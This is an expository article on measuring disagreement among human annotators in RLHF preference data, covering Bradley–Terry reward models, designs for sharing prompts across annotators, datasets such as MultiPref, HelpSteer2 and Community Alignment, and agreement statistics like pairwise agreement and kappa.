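# Measuring disagreement in human preference data by giving several annotators the same prompts

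## Preference data, reward models and annotators

Preference data are records of which answer people choose when a language model gives them several. Developers use them to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most preference datasets hold one person's choice per question, so they cannot be used to tell whether a different person would have chosen differently. The direct way to find out is to show several people the same question and answers.

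Preference data is needed because a language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which teaches it to continue text rather than answer people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage. Given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model produces George W. Bush's name and then unrelated text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

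Lambert describes RLHF as three steps. Developers train a model to follow requests, collect human choices and fit a second model to them, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds the step of merging annotators' judgments, for instance by majority vote, which applies only when several people have judged the same output.

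Language models now supply many of the preference judgments. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know how many of the judgments used in the latest systems come from humans and how many from AI, though the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### What a comparison records

An annotator is a person a developer pays or recruits to judge model responses. The annotator reads a prompt (the user's message) and two or more candidate responses, then chooses among them. Each choice an annotator records is called a comparison.

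*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. A reader could reasonably want either. The comparison consists of the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice. The chosen response may not be good, or even correct, because the annotator only judged it better than the other one.

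Some annotation screens record how strongly an annotator prefers one response over the other. A five-point scale can run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these answers to a binary choice before training. A slight preference and an overwhelming one can then be recorded identically in the training data.

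### From choices to a score

Turning choices into a number takes a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. Each response has a positive strength p, and

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Writing each strength as p = e^r gives every response a score r, which can be any real number, and the formula becomes

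P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.405 gives the higher-scoring response a 60% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

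A reward model is a model that developers train on comparisons to produce these scores. In practice they take a language model and attach a small extra layer, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response instead of a next word. For each comparison they compute a loss,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and adjust the model to make the average loss small. A gap of 2 in favour of the response that the annotator chose costs 0.13. The same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Confident mistakes are expensive, and this pulls the gaps towards the rates at which responses win. If annotators pick the concise answer in 60% of comparisons that look alike to the model, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), which is 0.405.

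*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. A public chatbot leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons from which to score about 130 models. A typical reward-modelling dataset with N responses has only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in just one. That is too few to estimate each response's score separately, so the reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. It learns any preference between short and long answers from different people judging different prompts.

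The score then trains the chatbot. The chatbot writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the chatbot to maximise

average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities over responses have moved from their starting values. It is needed because the score is only a proxy, and a chatbot trained to maximize the score alone can produce responses that score high but serve people badly. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point.

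Even with the restraint, small reward gaps can have large effects. Suppose that annotators favour the concise answer over the long one 60/40, giving it a reward lead of 0.405. If the starting model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the concise answer by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, and the chatbot gives it roughly 98% of the time. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they rely on the same kind of data.

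### One preference, many noisy readers

Pooled training means fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons without regard to who made which. Sun and colleagues spell out a set of assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry formula describes such a pool. Every response y to a prompt x has a fixed utility r(x, y), the same for everyone. Annotator A perceives that utility with a personal bias b, and prefers y1 exactly when

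r(x, y1) + b(x, y1, A) > r(x, y2) + b(x, y2, A)

In this model, each annotator's preference between the two responses is fixed, and the only randomness is in which annotator gets the prompt. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for each comparison, then a randomly drawn annotator prefers y1 with probability σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives Thurstone's older model and doesn't change the common utility.

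The common-preference assumption allows annotators to choose differently, but without any pattern in their differences. Under this assumption, an annotator who wanted brevity on the last prompt is no more likely than anyone else to want it on the next, and a 60/40 split can only mean that the concise response is slightly better by the common standard. But a population in which 60% of people strongly prefer the short response and 40% strongly prefer the long one also produces a 60/40 split, and so the same gap of 0.405. A good fit therefore doesn't show which description is true. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula can be derived from a different account of where the randomness comes from.

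One unstated premise of standard practice, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, is that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They accept this as a fair approximation where annotators understand the task in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that captures those views. Many comparisons between a plainly good response and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions.

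For Coyne, whether disagreement counts as noise depends on what the annotators are for. They may be standing in for the system's designers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". In that case each comparison has roughly one right answer, and an annotator who departs from it has made an error. But if a developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is what they are studying, and a majority vote discards it. The annotators' purpose seems the right place to start, because disagreement can't be classed as noise until it is clear what the annotations are meant to measure.

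Zhang and colleagues dispute the view that disagreement is noise. In the two datasets they examined, they attribute most disagreements to individual taste or ambiguous prompts rather than to annotators' mistakes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the preference model's training data. In any pooled dataset, this includes which annotator made the choice and what that annotator cares about. Lambert still lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

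### What one label per prompt conceals

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 prompts, one annotator compares a concise and a long response to each prompt. The concise response wins 600 times.

This result fits a population in which, on every prompt, 60% of people want the short answer and 40% want the long one. It fits equally well with a population in which everyone agrees on every prompt, wanting the short answer on 600 of them, perhaps because the question is simple, and the long answer on the other 400.

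Let q be the share of people who prefer the concise response on a given prompt. A single label from a random annotator favours the concise response with probability q, so a count over many prompts with one label each estimates only the average of q. An average of 0.6 could mean that q = 0.6 on every prompt, that q = 1 on 60% of prompts and q = 0 on the rest, or many other distributions. Collecting one label each on another ten thousand prompts would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not show which of these distributions produced it.

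Having a second annotator label each prompt would distinguish the divided population from the unanimous one. In the divided population, two randomly chosen people differ with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so they would make opposite choices on about 480 of the 1,000 prompts. In the unanimous population, they would never differ.

The distinction matters for what a developer should do next. If people are unanimous, a chatbot that always answers briefly gets 400 prompts wrong, and a reward model that learned to recognise those prompts would cure the fault. If people are divided, brief answers disappoint four in ten on every prompt, and better recognition of prompts does nothing for them. (Whether any single score could serve such a population is a further question.)

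Single labels give some indirect evidence of disagreement. If a dataset records who made each comparison, and prompts were assigned to annotators at random, an annotator who always picks the concise response will stand out from one who never does. This method detects only preferences that hold across many prompts, and it does not identify the prompts on which people disagree. The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons also provides evidence, but it is ambiguous. In the divided population, no model that ignores who is choosing can predict more than 60% of choices on average, but 60% accuracy could also mean that the model has failed to learn which questions call for a short answer.

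Developers have mostly collected one label per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors but had only one of them label most comparisons, to save money. They listed this as a limitation, since several labels per example could help identify where contractors disagree and where one model is therefore unlikely to suit them all. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. On a subset with enough repeated comparisons, they found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%, a modest gain for three times the labour. A team that wants to match the researchers' judgment may well do better to label new prompts instead, but it then gives up most of its evidence about how the annotators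 differ from one another.

### The shared prompt

In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) could not calculate how far their annotators agreed, because every annotator had received completely different samples. They ran into this problem after collecting their data, when they wanted to report agreement. They had recruited 100 crowdworkers to watch pairs of three-second videos of simulated robots and mark which one showed more of some attribute, such as speed or "humanness" (likeness to human movement). Each worker gave 120 labels, which made 4,000 labels for each of the three robots.

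For speed and torso height on one of the robots, the researchers could check the labels against true values from the physics simulator, and the labels matched these about 85% of the time. There is no true value for humanness, or for which answer about necklaces is better. So the researchers asked their annotators to take part again. Three agreed, and all three judged the same 100 randomly selected pairs of videos. They gave the same answer on 84% of the pairs for speed and on 72% for humanness. Three volunteers out of a hundred are too few to support firm conclusions about the other 97, but their labels allowed the researchers to calculate agreement between annotators directly, which the original 12,000 labels did not.

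For a chatbot, the counterpart of such a pair is a shared prompt, which several annotators judge with the same candidate responses. The overlap, K, is the number of annotators who judge the same prompt and responses. It was 1 in the original AlignDiff collection and 3 in the repeat. The responses must be the same as well as the prompt, because two people who see different pairs of answers can choose differently without disagreeing. Public datasets with this design include MultiPref, the source of the necklace prompt. Four annotators judge each pair in that dataset.

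Giving several annotators the same prompt shows only whether they choose the same response when given the same options. In the necklace example, they chose different responses.

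## What it means for annotators to share a prompt

Researchers can assign the same prompts to several annotators in different ways, and their choice limits which questions about disagreement they can answer. Each table below shows one design, with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt. A letter is the annotator's choice (A for a concise response, B for a long one), and a dash means the annotator never saw the prompt.

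### Four designs

In a complete design, every annotator judges every prompt.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | A | A |
| Annotator 2 | A | A | A | A |
| Annotator 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Annotator 4 | B | B | B | B |

AlignDiff used this design when three volunteers labelled the same 100 pairs of videos. Every annotator labels every prompt, so no labels are missing, but the number of comparisons is the number of annotators times the number of prompts. With 1,000 people and 1,000 prompts, that would be a million comparisons.

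A rotating design fixes the overlap K and lets the people change from prompt to prompt. With K = 2 it looks like this:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | – | – | B |
| Annotator 2 | A | B | – | – |
| Annotator 3 | – | A | B | – |
| Annotator 4 | – | – | B | B |

The number of annotations is now only K times the number of prompts, however large the workforce. But some pairs of annotators, such as 1 and 3, have no prompt in common, so nobody can compare them directly.

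Some projects combine a shared set of prompts with prompts that the annotators write themselves, because a researcher's prompts may be nothing like what people ask a chatbot.

| | Shared 1 | Shared 2 | Written by 1 | Written by 2 | Written by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | B | – | – |
| Annotator 2 | A | B | – | A | – |
| Annotator 3 | B | B | – | – | A |

Only the two shared columns can show disagreement. On the others the overlap is 1.

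A fourth option is to give each annotator a random subset of a common pool. The overlap then varies by chance.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | – | B | A | – | – |
| Annotator 2 | B | A | – | A | – | – |
| Annotator 3 | – | – | B | B | – | A |
| Annotator 4 | A | – | – | – | B | B |
| Overlap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

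In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) gave overlapping sets of prompts to 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, so about 1,000 people in each country judged each prompt. Because the prompts were assigned at random, the people who judged one prompt should resemble the people who judged another.

### Three to five annotators on each pair

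MultiPref, the source of the necklace example, has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer a response. That is an average of about two pairs per prompt, and two people who judged different pairs for the same prompt do not count towards the overlap.

Two of the four annotators on each MultiPref pair have a graduate degree in a relevant field, and the other two are ordinary crowdworkers. All four choose a response or declare a tie, mark any preference as clear or slight, and rate helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. The design is rotating, with annotators drawn from a pool that *ResponseRank* counts as 227 people and Zhang, Wang and colleagues count as 189, or roughly 200 pairs per person. Because each pair has two annotators of each kind, a researcher can check whether disagreement is between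 specialists and laypeople or within one of those groups.

HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, also rotates its annotators, but in its original form they scored responses instead of choosing between them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had each annotator read two responses to a prompt, one after the other, and score each from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. (Zhang, Wang and colleagues number the same scale 1 to 5.) To get a comparison, a researcher has to subtract one response's score from the other's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat a one-point difference in helpfulness as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

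Subtracting one response's score from the other's makes sense only because the same person scored both. Otherwise a strict annotator's 2 and a generous annotator's 4 would look like a preference. Subtraction can still miss a preference, since two responses can both deserve a 3 when one is better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2025) released the direct choices that annotators had made between responses alongside the scores. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators' combined choice still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time.

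The number of annotators per response in HelpSteer2 also depends on the scores they give. Three annotators score each response first, and if their helpfulness scores differ by more than two points, two more annotators score it. The average was 3.41 annotators, which implies that about one response in five needed the extra two. This is a reasonable way to settle on a score, but it can distort measurements of disagreement. Five annotators form ten pairs and three annotators form three, so a researcher who pools all the pairs will count the most disputed responses about three times as heavily as the rest.

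### Ten or more annotators on each prompt

Zhang, Milli and colleagues followed their survey with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators first judged responses to a shared set of prompts that the team had prepared, on everyday matters such as travel plans and professional emails, and then started their own conversations. Each time they picked one of four responses. The team instructed them to go by their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value.

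At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The team prepared only 1,146 prompts in English, which translators put into the other languages, so the larger figure apparently counts each language version separately. A researcher who compares French with Brazilian annotators therefore also relies on the translators.

A single choice among four responses shows that the annotator prefers the chosen one to the other three, but not how they would order those three. Two annotators who rank the responses A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D will make different choices even though they agree on five of the six possible pairs.

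Many of the comparisons in Community Alignment don't involve shared prompts. Conversations ran for two to four turns, and the annotator wrote every message after the first, so only the first comparison in a conversation can involve a shared prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, or about 2.6 per conversation. Roughly three in five comparisons therefore have an overlap of 1, and the conversations that annotators opened themselves raise that share further.

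The necklace question shows why later turns stop being shared. Suppose two annotators receive it as their opening prompt. One picks the short answer and writes back that the gift is for her mother. The other picks the long list and asks about prices. The chatbot then responds to two different messages, each with a different conversation behind it. Even if both annotators had typed the same words, they would almost certainly see different responses, because the model generates new ones each time.

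Researchers can keep later turns shared by fixing the conversation in advance. About 29% of HelpSteer2's samples have several turns. For these, Wang, Dong and colleagues took the user's messages from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and had one of NVIDIA's models write the earlier replies. Every annotator then read the same history and judged the same final pair. However, they were judging a stranger's conversation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues note the same limitation in their survey, since people might apply different criteria to their own prompts.

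OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study with still more annotators on a typical prompt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each received between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour for a chatbot is a matter of opinion, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They ranked four responses to each prompt. A full ranking gives the annotator's preference in all six pairs of responses, twice as many as picking only the best response would. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release from the same study, reports 986 prompts after cleaning, with an average of 16.7 participants each.

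Even participants who shared a prompt did not judge all the same things. They ranked the responses and rated six criteria that a good answer might meet, but they could also add their own criteria, which nobody else saw. If a participant adds that the answer should cite real trials of basic income and rates this highly, the ratings do not show whether the other participants would agree or object.

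Hitzig and colleagues later invited people back to test the criteria. The 685 who returned judged only prompts they had seen before, but two of the three responses were new, so the follow-up cannot show whether anyone's original ranking was stable.

### Safety ratings and personal conversations

DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, applies the same idea to safety. Several annotators rate each conversation, and the dataset keeps their individual ratings. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, praise how carefully the DICES team recruited a wide range of people, which lets researchers relate safety ratings to demographic groups. But the annotators rate safety rather than compare responses, and two people can disagree about whether a response is safe while both prefer it to the alternative.

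PRISM is close to the opposite of a shared-prompt dataset, because participants chose what to talk about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants filled in a survey about their background, described their values in their own words and said what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

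The result is an unusually full picture of each annotator, but only one annotator judged each prompt. PRISM therefore has no direct record of two people disagreeing about the same response, even though Kirk and colleagues encouraged people to raise controversial subjects because they expected disagreement there. Comparing groups does not easily solve this problem. Kirk and colleagues found that some demographic groups raised certain topics more often than others, so if older and younger participants give different ratings, they may have asked about different things.

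### Why annotator identifiers matter

When several annotators judge the same prompt, researchers can see whether people disagree about it, and when each annotator judges several prompts, they can see whether that person's choices follow a pattern. PRISM has several prompts per annotator but only one annotator per prompt. A poll that hired new people for every prompt could show disagreement on each prompt, but not whether any one person's choices follow a pattern. Researchers need several annotators per prompt and several prompts per annotator to find groups of people who want different things from the same prompts.

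They also need identifiers, the codes that link all of one annotator's choices. In the complete design drawn earlier, every prompt splits two against two, because annotators 1 and 2 always want the concise response and annotators 3 and 4 always want the long one. If the makers delete the identifiers, only four even splits remain. The following table produces the same four splits:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
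|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | B | B |
| Annotator 2 | A | B | A | B |
| Annotator 3 | B | A | B | A |
| Annotator 4 | B | B | A | A |

In this version everyone picks the concise response twice and the long one twice, so nobody has a general preference for either. A developer might serve the two camps in the first population with two differently trained chatbots, but that wouldn't help the second population, whose disagreements depend on the prompt or perhaps come from carelessness.

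Even with identifiers, two particular annotators may have very little in common. K people on one prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs of annotators, and a workforce of M people contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs. If assignment is random, the average number of items that two given annotators share, out of P, is

P × K(K − 1) / (M(M − 1))

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Items two given annotators share, on average |
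|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | about 17 | 0.3 |
| MultiPref | 4 | 2.4 |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey, one country | about 1,000 | 6.7 |

OpenAI's study has four times MultiPref's overlap, but any two of its participants are much less likely to have judged the same prompt, because each saw at most 20 of nearly a thousand. The HelpSteer2 figure is consistent with Wang, Dong and colleagues' report that their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely worked on the same sets of samples. Because individuals have so few prompts in common, researchers mostly have to compare groups, which requires each annotator's identifier to link to a profile as well as a list of choices.

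Identifiers also let a researcher tell two people's labels from one person's label entered twice. Hitzig and colleagues grouped judgments by annotator when they calculated margins of error, because twenty rankings from one person are weaker evidence about a population than twenty from different people. They also needed to know who had seen each prompt so they could send it to the same people again. The identifiers don't have to be names, and PRISM uses pseudonymous codes.

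### Whether Community Alignment was the first

Community Alignment was not the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompts, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it "the first preference dataset to include prompt-level overlap in annotators". Their footnote fairly excludes DICES, which covers safety ratings rather than general preferences. But in MultiPref, from 2024, four people chose between the same two responses, and its full title includes the word "multi-annotated". Zhang, Wang and colleagues also cite AlpacaFarm, which Dubois and colleagues published in 2023, as an existing dataset with several preference judgments. The table comparing Community Alignment with earlier datasets includes only PRISM and an Anthropic dataset, both with one annotator per prompt.

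HelpSteer2 is a less clear counterexample. At least three people judged every response, but they gave scores rather than preferences. NVIDIA also published only the average scores at first, so outsiders could not compare different annotators' scores for the same response. HelpSteer2-Preference, published in October 2024, resolves the first problem because its annotators chose directly between responses.

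In their conclusion, Zhang, Milli and colleagues claim more narrowly that theirs is the first dataset with overlap "along with natural language explanations for choices". This claim is also doubtful, because three to five annotators judged each HelpSteer2-Preference task and wrote justifications for their choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained models on up to three of these justifications per task.

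A claim about Community Alignment's combined depth and breadth is easier to defend. MultiPref has at most four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has at most five. Community Alignment has ten or more on thousands of everyday prompts in five languages, and its team asked annotators for their own opinions. OpenAI's August 2025 study averages more annotators per prompt, but it has fewer than a thousand prompts, all on value-sensitive subjects, and it included only people who could read English.

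### How published datasets lost their disagreements

Collecting several labels per prompt helps outsiders only if the labels are published, and HelpSteer2's first release left many out. Suppose three annotators score a response's helpfulness at 0, 3 and 4. Because these scores are far apart, two more people rate the response, giving it 1 and 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues kept the three scores closest together, here 3, 4 and 4, which average about 3.7. A user of the published dataset couldn't tell that two of the five annotators had found the response nearly useless.

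If even the three closest scores were more than two points apart, the team dropped the prompt and both its responses. This removed about 10% of samples. Quality control also removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others. In total, roughly half of all annotations were excluded from the dataset for various reasons.

Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings. Their aim was to train a strong reward model, and the one they built topped a public leaderboard in June 2024. The filtering served that aim but made the release close to useless for studying disagreement.

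Wang, Bukharin and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2-Preference similarly. Its scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. If three annotators answer −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to an overall preference of 0. They excluded the 22% of samples with an overall preference of 0 from training, as well as the 10% of tasks with the widest spread of answers. This raised the annotators' agreement from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement, although no annotator changed an answer.

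Quality control can remove careless annotators without penalising disagreement. The Community Alignment team mixed tests into its annotators' training in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. A request for a school essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. The team removed anyone who failed twice. Careless annotators will often fail such a test, but anyone who reads the responses should pass, even if their tastes are unusual.

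Many of the lost labels came out later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who include three of HelpSteer2's creators, published the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also restored the items left out of the first HelpSteer2 release, which increased it from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000. Xu, Santosh and Plank want other dataset makers to publish individual annotations too, partly so that researchers can study ties and train reward models that predict a spread of opinion. Each of the 40,476 samples in NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3 includes an overall score and the preferences of up to three annotators, each with a short reason.

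When a dataset includes each annotator's label, users who want only one label per pair can still derive it, but they can't recover four people's choices from a majority label. For example, *ResponseRank* draws one of MultiPref's four annotations at random for each pair, to imitate an ordinary preference dataset, and tests its models against the majority label.

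## Agreement and disagreement as measured quantities

Researchers can summarise one set of labels with very different numbers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to choose between two AI-written research reports on the same question. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and Fleiss's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.428. A reader could accurately report that two experts disagree 29% of the time, that 42% of comparisons are contested, or that agreement is "moderate".

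### Counting pairs of annotators

The simplest measure is raw pairwise agreement, the share of annotator pairs who made the same choice. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula for one item. If K annotators judge it and x_c of them choose option c, then

agreement = Σ x_c(x_c − 1) / (K(K − 1))

where the sum runs over the options. The disagreement rate is one minus this figure, and researchers average it over prompts to describe a whole dataset. It estimates how often a second person, drawn at random, would choose differently from the first.

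When there are only two responses, k annotators choose A and K − k choose B. They form k(K − k) disagreeing pairs out of K(K − 1)/2, so

disagreement rate = 2k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))

Four annotators can split in three ways.

| Split | Disagreeing pairs | Disagreement rate | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3–1 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2–2 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0 |

The majority margin is |2k − K|/K, the gap between the two responses' shares of the vote. It measures how decisive the vote was, which matters to a developer who plans to keep only the majority label.

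The disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of disagreement in the population from which the annotators come. Let p be the share of that population who would choose A. Two people drawn at random differ with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). This holds for every pair of annotators, so the expected share of disagreeing pairs is also 2p(1 − p), whatever K is. The algebra gives the same answer. Since k has mean Kp and variance Kp(1 − p),

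E[k(K − k)] = K²p − Kp(1 − p) − K²p² = K(K − 1)p(1 − p)

and multiplying by 2/(K(K − 1)) leaves 2p(1 − p).

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for a single prompt. A 2–2 split gives 0.67, although 2p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.5. In an evenly divided population, four annotators split 2–2 three times in eight, split 3–1 half the time and are unanimous one time in eight. The average estimate is 3/8 × 0.67 + 1/2 × 0.50 = 0.5, which is the true value. Using the vote share k/K in place of p gives 0.375 for a 3–1 split and an estimate that is a quarter too low on average. The majority margin is also biased in a small panel. The true margin in this population is 0, but four annotators produce an average margin of 0.375.

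All this assumes that the researcher fixes K, the number of annotators per prompt, before seeing any labels. Suppose the true disagreement rate is 0.32, and a project hires two annotators per prompt and adds a third only when they differ. Every disputed prompt then ends in a 2–1 split, where two of the three pairs disagree, so it scores 0.67 rather than 1 and the average over prompts is 0.21. Pooling all the pairs gives 0.39 instead, because disputed prompts supply more pairs than the rest, as they do in HelpSteer2. Counting only the first two annotators on every prompt recovers 0.32.

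Pairwise agreement is also not an upper limit on how well a model can predict preferences. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels, and conclude that their own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. But 71.4% is how often one expert matches another, and they scored the model against the majority label. If the same share of experts dissented on every pair, 71.4% agreement would imply that about 83% favoured the more popular report. A model that always picked that report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time. Their model therefore probably has much more room to improve than they suggest.

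### What small panels miss

A panel of annotators can be unanimous even when the population is divided. If 20% of people dissent, the chance that four annotators all agree is 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or 41%. Ten annotators are still unanimous 11% of the time.

| Share of people who dissent | 2 annotators unanimous | 4 annotators unanimous | 10 annotators unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
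| 10% | 82% | 66% | 35% |
| 20% | 68% | 41% | 11% |
| 40% | 52% | 16% | 1% |

A small minority is easy to miss on any one prompt. Even a group of ten annotators will usually include no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

The share of contested comparisons depends on panel size for the same reason. With 20% dissent on every prompt, a researcher would find 32% of comparisons contested with two annotators, 59% with four and 89% with ten, even though the population is the same and the expected disagreement rate is 0.32 in all three cases. A reported contested share therefore needs to be accompanied by K.

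### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who ignored the responses and clicked at random would still agree about half the time. Kappa is a way of allowing for this. Moons and Vandervieren give its general form as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

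Cohen's and Fleiss's kappas calculate the agreement expected by chance, P_e, differently. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and uses each one's own label frequencies, so P_e = Σ a_c b_c, where a_c and b_c are the fractions of the time they choose option c. Fleiss's kappa allows more annotators and pools their labels, so P_e = Σ p_c², where p_c is option c's share of all the labels.

The choice between Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa can matter a great deal. Suppose one annotator always picks the concise response and another always picks the long one. They never agree, so P_o is 0. Cohen's P_e is also 0, because two people with those habits could never agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is then 0, which means chance-level agreement. In Fleiss's version, each option has half of the labels, so P_e is 0.5 and kappa is −1, which means complete opposition. Real datasets rarely show such a gap. Lv and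 colleagues got an average of 0.412 for Cohen's kappa and 0.428 for Fleiss's.

Kappa can also be written as one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, which makes it easier to interpret. With q again as the share of people who prefer the concise response on a given prompt, Fleiss's kappa in a large dataset is

κ = 1 − (average of 2q(1 − q)) / (2q̄(1 − q̄))

where q̄ is the average of q over all prompts. By this formula, the hypothetical dataset in which the concise response won on 600 of 1,000 prompts has a kappa of 1 if people are unanimous on each prompt, and 0 if they split 60/40 on every one. Kappa is thus a measure of how far the particular prompt and responses determine the choice. A kappa near 0 can come from people clicking at random or from two camps with firm and opposite tastes, and telling these apart takes other evidence.

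In preference data, kappa depends on how the researcher names the options. Suppose that on every prompt, 90% of people prefer the concise response, so two people agree 82% of the time. If the researcher records each choice as "concise" or "long", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the researcher instead shuffles the order on screen and records the same choices as "first" or "second", each label turns up half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. Lv and colleagues' result fits the "first or second" case, since 71.4% agreement with 50% expected by chance gives a kappa of exactly 0.428.

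### When one label is rare

Chance agreement rises when nearly all labels are the same, so high raw agreement can mean very little. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners classified 60 eyes by whether they passed a breeding check. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those were passes, and kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the data to 27 agreed passes and 26 agreed failures, with the same 88% agreement, raised kappa to 0.77.

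The same problem affects a dataset of AI agents' behaviour. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of actions, such as messages an agent might send on a user's behalf. Annotators marked whether each action leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed, then chose the action they preferred.

Two annotators gave the same "omit" label 75.8% of the time, nearly as often as they gave the same "leak" label (78.4%). But annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything. Two people who applied the label at random, at that rate, would agree with probability

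0.165² + 0.835² = 0.724

and so

κ = (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.12

For leaks, which annotators marked on more than half of responses, chance agreement is only about 51% and kappa is 0.558.

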